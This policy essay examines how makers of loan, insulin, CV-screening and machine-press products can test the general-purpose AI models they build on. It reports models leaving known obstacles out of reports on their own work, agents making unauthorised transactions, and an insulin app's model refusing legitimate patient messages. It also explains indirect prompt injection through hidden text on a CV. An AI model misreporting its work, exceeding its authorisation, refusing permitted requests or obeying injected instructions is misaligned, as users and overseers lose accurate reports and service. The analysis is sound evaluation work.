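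Anthropic includes BBQ in a 2026 system card, alongside tests of election integrity and political even-handedness. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) defines even-handedness as treating opposing views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. Political opinion isn't a protected trait under federal employment law, so a good score for even-handedness doesn't help the CV vendor much. Fortune (2025) connects the industry's interest in political bias to the Trump administration's procurement rules. Banks and hospitals could probably get more useful tests the same way, by making them a condition of purchase.

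On health, OpenAI reports several versions of HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that it grades against rubrics written by doctors. Astra scored 68.2 out of 100 on the version for clinicians. Long answers tend to earn more points, so OpenAI adjusts the score for length:

adjusted score = raw score − 1.47 × (average length − 2,000) ÷ 500

Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which reduces its score to 64.7. That score is weak evidence about an insulin app that mostly records numbers and repeats a dose in one sentence. OpenAI also corrected Astra's HealthBench figures on 22 September because it had misconfigured the test, so a product maker that copied the original figures in the first fortnight had the wrong ones.

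Some of the robustness tests are relevant to the CV vendor. In an indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model will read, such as white text on a CV that tells it to rank the applicant first. In OpenAI's automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for an earlier model. The testing company Gray Swan tried 1,810 other attacks and estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios. Those attacks involved coding, software tools and computer use, so the vendor should still test the model on CVs with hidden instructions.

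A developer may also fix a problem in its own product and leave it in the model. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It largely solved this by changing the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat service, while it worked on a fix through training. A health app that connects to the model directly doesn't receive that system prompt, so its maker has to write and test something similar.

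In OpenAI's workplace tests, instructions on when to ask the user for approval cut the rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra.

| Product | Closest published tests | What the product maker still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Loan tool | Factual errors in chats that users had flagged | Whether the stated reasons caused the refusal, and whether race or sex changes the answer |
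| Insulin app | HealthBench, needless refusals | Wrongly recorded readings by accent, and refusals of its own patients' messages |
| CV tool | BBQ, prompt injection | Impact ratios at customers' cut-offs, and the link between scores and job performance |
| Press | Unauthorised or destructive actions on a computer | Errors in typed machine settings, and proof that none can disable a guard |

#### What the special products and usage policies add

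OpenAI's healthcare products come with more evidence. HIT Consultant (2026) reports that 260 licensed physicians contributed to the GPT-5.2 models behind the January launch, and that doctors red-teamed the models by trying to provoke unsafe answers. In a live study with the clinic operator Penda Health, an OpenAI-powered assistant reduced errors in diagnosis and treatment. That is good evidence for an assistant that supports clinicians in primary care, but an insulin app for patients would need its own study. OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*, from November, announces agents that operate software, better clinical answers and connections to healthcare tools. Anthropic's product for financial firms, launched in 2025, mainly connects Claude to market data for analysts, which won't help a lender explain why it refused a loan.

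The companies' usage policies also set conditions on sensitive uses. OpenAI's October 2025 policy prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas including credit, employment, medicine and safety components of products. Anthropic's 2025 policy required customers to have a qualified professional review consumer-facing output in fields such as health, finance and employment, and to disclose the use of AI. Both companies revise these policies, so a product maker should check the current text.

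Those conditions cover all four example products but don't specify an error rate or how thorough the review must be. A loan officer who only clicks "confirm" might satisfy the wording. The insulin app may not satisfy it, because no clinician can read every message before the patient does. Its maker would have to argue that the clinician's advance approval of the dosing plan is enough.

### Testing uses instead of models

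Wang and colleagues argue that regulators should generally write rules for what AI does in a particular use, and not for the model. They identify four differences between general-purpose models and the task-specific tools that most existing rules assume:

| | Task-specific credit model | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | One known task with known harms | Loans, legal drafts and children's stories, which have different harms |
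| Evaluation | Compares predictions with what borrowers did | Has no single correct target, and results depend on prompts and fine-tuning |
| Legal questions | Mainly discrimination, privacy and due process | Also copyright, defamation, fraud and help with weapons |
| Supply chain | Developer and lender often work together | Several companies change the product in turn |

The difference in evaluation matters most for testing. An evaluator of a credit model knows what it should predict and which inputs it will receive. Another evaluator with the same data can reproduce the result. A benchmark of "reasoning" doesn't measure how well a model makes loan decisions. Wang and colleagues make the same criticism of California's vetoed bill SB 1047, which would have required developers to assess a model's capacity for critical harm before release, without knowing how customers would use it.

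Rules about technology can also push companies towards a different technology with the same risk. The EU's restrictions on genetically modified crops targeted recombinant DNA methods, so seed producers turned to using chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, which may be just as risky. Similarly, a hiring rule that covered only large language models might lead vendors to use smaller models that were no fairer.

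The supply chain also complicates liability. Under the American component parts doctrine, the supplier of a part is generally liable if the part was defective or if the supplier played a substantial role in integrating it into the product. A court can examine a faulty valve after an accident, but fine-tuning changes the model itself, so it may be hard to tell which company's work caused a failure.

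Testing only the uses of a model can duplicate work without fixing the underlying fault. If forty CV-screening vendors build on a model that gives Black men lower scores, all forty may pay to discover the same fault, and none of them can correct the shared model. Some dangers also need attention before anyone has built a product. For example, a regulator can't wait to see how customers use a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

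Wang and colleagues make an exception for that second case. They would accept rules on the technology itself if rules on its use are impractical, if the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and if the benefits outweigh the costs. Weapons might meet all three conditions, while bias in hiring fails the first because employment law already regulates the use. They say developers keep control of the core model in the case of the forty vendors and shouldn't escape responsibility. That seems right, but it doesn't settle what a developer should do about bias.

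### Research by developers, evaluation in context

Raman and colleagues assign different work to each company. They refuse to set a fairness threshold, such as an impact ratio of 0.8, for a model with no particular use. They say developers should instead study how their choices affect fairness in later products. For example, developers could measure which biases survive fine-tuning, how much new data it takes to reduce them, and whether safeguards hold up when someone tries to provoke extreme outputs. A developer that can't afford this research should release enough information for outsiders to do it.

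They also want developers to disclose their customers. If a product discriminates, the developer can blame the vendor's prompt and the vendor can blame the model, and an outsider may not even know which model the product uses. A regulator could also use a customer list to see where several vendors might be repeating one model's mistakes.

The proposal dates back to at least January 2024, when a commentary published by Brookings pointed out that only AI companies had the usage data needed for a broad picture of how people use AI, and asked them to share it. The commentary said that surveys would miss malicious or embarrassing uses.

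Deployers, in Raman and colleagues' broad sense, would disclose how they use the model, which groups their users belong to and how the product personalises its answers. They would also evaluate it in several ways, since different methods detect different faults. These include benchmarks run on invented cases before release and incident reports from real people afterwards. Some tests need inside access, and others need an outsider with no stake in the result. A patient can report a dangerous dose, but a rejected applicant can't see that the tool rejects women more often, so complaints alone would miss that pattern.

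Information alone doesn't protect anyone, as New York City's audit law shows. Customer lists are commercially sensitive, and small deployers may lack the data or staff for a proper evaluation. For example, a clinic with three doctors can't measure an insulin app's errors separately for ten accents.

Raman and colleagues would let companies reserve some disclosures for auditors and agencies, and would scale the duties to a company's resources. Scaling needs care, because a patient at a small clinic faces the same danger as one at a large hospital. The app's maker could instead pool results from all its clinics. Raman and colleagues expect the information to support later enforcement, which works where a sector regulator has a standard to apply, but less well in federal lending now that the effects test is gone.

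### One form for every test

Even good tests are hard to compare if each company describes them differently. The Fairness Card proposed by Vladimirova and colleagues would have eight sections, shown here with invented entries for the CV tool:

| Section | What the CV vendor might enter |
|---|---|
| Model and system | Version of 1 November, with the vendor's scoring prompt and no fine-tuning |
| Intended use | First screening of warehouse supervisors, not promotions |
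| Harms covered | Lower scores for equally good CVs, and refusals to score |
| Groups | Sex, race and their combinations, suggested by names |
| Procedure | 400 CVs, five prompt wordings, ten runs each, with refusals counted separately |
| Measures and pass marks | Impact ratio and name-swap difference, with an alarm at 0.85 set in advance |
| Fixes and side effects | An instruction to ignore career gaps, after which more CVs come back as "unclear" |
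| Monitoring | The same test at every model update, with changes published |

With these details, an employer could see that the test covered its kind of job, and an auditor could repeat the test. Vladimirova and colleagues want commercial cards to cover the finished product, including its filters. A company that can't release its test data should explain why and say who had access to it.

The scoring method belongs on the card because it can change the result. In Anthropic's 2025 comparison of political even-handedness, graded by Claude models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% and Llama 4 scored 66%. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports the results of having GPT-5 regrade 250 of the prompts. The two graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them was neutral and seemed helpful but hadn't done what the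 user asked. A CV vendor faces the same choice when it decides whether "unclear" counts as neutral or as a refusal.

Critics could fairly say that a standard form encourages box-ticking and makes a contested measure look objective. Vladimirova and colleagues reply that the card standardises disclosure but leaves the definition of fairness open, so readers can at least see and dispute the choices. They concede that companies can game it by picking flattering prompts, and that it doesn't directly fix unfair decisions about jobs or credit.

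An auditor could make gaming harder by adding wordings that the vendor hasn't seen. The form would also suit tests unrelated to fairness. If the insulin app's maker used it to record its prompts, accents, scoring and refusals, a hospital could compare two apps without guessing whether their error rates were measured the same way.

### Meeting the strictest standard everywhere

A developer might prefer to find the toughest requirement in any sector and build one model to meet it. Companies do something similar with national laws. The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for the way companies follow EU rules worldwide, often because one strict version costs less than several different ones. In 2018, Microsoft extended the main rights in the EU's data protection law to its consumer customers everywhere, so it had one set of procedures to maintain.

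The approach works when meeting the stricter requirement also meets the weaker one. For example, a safety function that reaches performance level e also satisfies level d. Similarly, if a developer gives every customer as much notice of updates as medical device makers need, lenders get enough notice too.

Many of the requirements in the four sectors can't be ranked by strictness. A model cautious enough for the press could turn away too many of the insulin app's patients. Equal selection rates and equal error rates usually conflict, and neither is a stricter form of the other. New York's hiring audit requires data on race and sex that US lenders generally aren't allowed to ask for on a car loan.

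Keeping hiring data for the four years California requires would also satisfy the shorter minimums in Colorado and the EU. But EU data protection law requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need, so keeping a European applicant's data that long could violate it.

Strict settings can also block good uses. Raman and colleagues give the example of old property deeds with clauses that barred people of certain races from buying or living in a home. A model trained never to produce racist language might be useless for finding those clauses.

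A defender of the approach could limit it to procedures such as security, documentation and notice of changes, where more is usually better. That version is sensible, but companies may not adopt it voluntarily. Wang and colleagues cite an argument that companies are likely to exploit the AI Act's geographical limits to serve EU customers without meeting the Act's duties.

### A separate version for each sector

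The opposite approach is to give each sector its own model, or the same model with settings fixed for that sector. A change made for hiring would then not affect the insulin app, and each version could have its own refusal rules.

Developers already do both. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers a life sciences model that was tested in medicinal chemistry and genomics, has its own biological risk assessment, and is available only to trusted users. Anthropic sells one underlying model as Mythos 5.1 and, with added filters, as Fable 5.1. It designed those filters to block the same potentially risky exchanges as Fable 5's, apart from some changes that allow more security research.

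Separate models multiply the testing. Suppose a developer releases six updates a year, its general tests take ten days, and each sector's tests take five:

- One shared model needs 6 × (10 + 4 × 5) = 180 days of testing a year.
- Four separate models need 6 × 4 × (10 + 5) = 360 days.

Those are days of work, which teams can do in parallel, but the second plan still takes twice as much work. The developer also has to apply every urgent correction four times. If it supports two releases of each model, it has eight versions to track, and the sector with the fewest customers will probably get its corrections last. Fine-tuning can cause harm outside the sector it was meant for, so a separate medical model needs the general tests as well as the medical ones.

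Fixed settings on a shared model avoid most of this, because the developer runs the general tests only once. The developer still has to test each set of filters and instructions and record who uses which. The settings also can't remove a fault in the model itself. For example, race can still affect an applicant's score even if a filter stops the CV tool from mentioning it.

Labeling a model a "hiring version" could also bring the developer under Colorado's new law, and selling a complete screening agent could expose it to claims like those against Workday. Employers might take the label as proof that the model has been validated. The developer's lawyers may therefore prefer a model with no stated purpose. But applicants would be better off with the hiring version, because somebody would then owe the vendor an explanation of the model's limitations.

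### One update, four products

Suppose the developer releases a new version that resists attacks better, refuses more dangerous requests and scores higher on the developer's health benchmark. All four product makers have set their software to use the latest version, so all four products change the same day.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced the new models for its workplace chat product, its coding product and outside developers at the same time. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that jailbreak resistance had got worse, so it adjusted when the models refuse high-risk requests. OpenAI also reported that the models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their own work.

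An update can matter even if the model stays the same. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a change to a filter that had been sending some biology questions to a less capable model. The change cut those diversions by about 85%, including for everyday questions about symptoms and lab results. This helps most health products, but some of their answers now come from a different model than the one their makers tested.

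In the example, each maker replays saved cases on the old and new versions:

| Product | Result on the old version | Result on the new version | What the maker should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan tool | 3% of applications change category on a rerun | 9% differ from the old version's category | Have loan officers read the changed cases and recheck the refusal reasons |
| Insulin app | Per 1,000 messages, 6 wrong readings and 10 needless refusals | 4 wrong readings and 45 needless refusals | Stay on the old version |
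| CV tool | Passes 50% of men and 42% of women | Passes 56% of men and 44% of women | Adjust the cut-off for everyone and test again |
| Press | 2 of 500 instructions give a wrong setting | 3 of 500 give a wrong setting | Switch, if the speed limit and light curtain are unchanged |

The developer's own tests would have shown none of this. The CV tool now passes more women than before, but its impact ratio has dropped from 0.84 to 0.79 because the pass rate for men rose more. The insulin app records readings slightly better but turns away more than four times as many patients. The press's extra error could easily be due to chance, and the machine's fixed limits make it harmless anyway.

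The makers can run these comparisons only if they know about the update and can still use the old version. For notice periods, applying the strictest standard to everyone does work. If the press builder needs a day, the lender two weeks, the CV vendor three weeks and the app maker eight, then eight weeks' notice with both versions available is enough for all of them. The developer can use a customer list to see whom to notify. Each maker can reuse the prompts and scoring from a completed card, so that a difference in the results comes from the model and not from a new test.

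Eight weeks is a long time at the current pace of releases. OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September, followed by *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October, the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 26 October and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. Some of these cover smaller models, but a maker that began testing Astra on its release day would have had a successor to test eleven weeks later. Makers of medical products will probably skip versions, so the developer has to keep old ones running longer than most of its other customers need.

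The overlap also has to end early if the old version turns out to have a serious security flaw. The developer could put a temporary filter in front of the old version while the app maker finishes testing, but the filter may refuse legitimate messages, so the app maker would have to count refusals again before relying on it.

With proper notice, the press could switch on the first day and the loan tool two weeks later. The CV vendor would need a third week to choose a new cut-off. The app maker would send the developer examples of the 45 messages that the new version wrongly refused, with patients' names removed. It would stay on the old version until a later one handled those messages properly.
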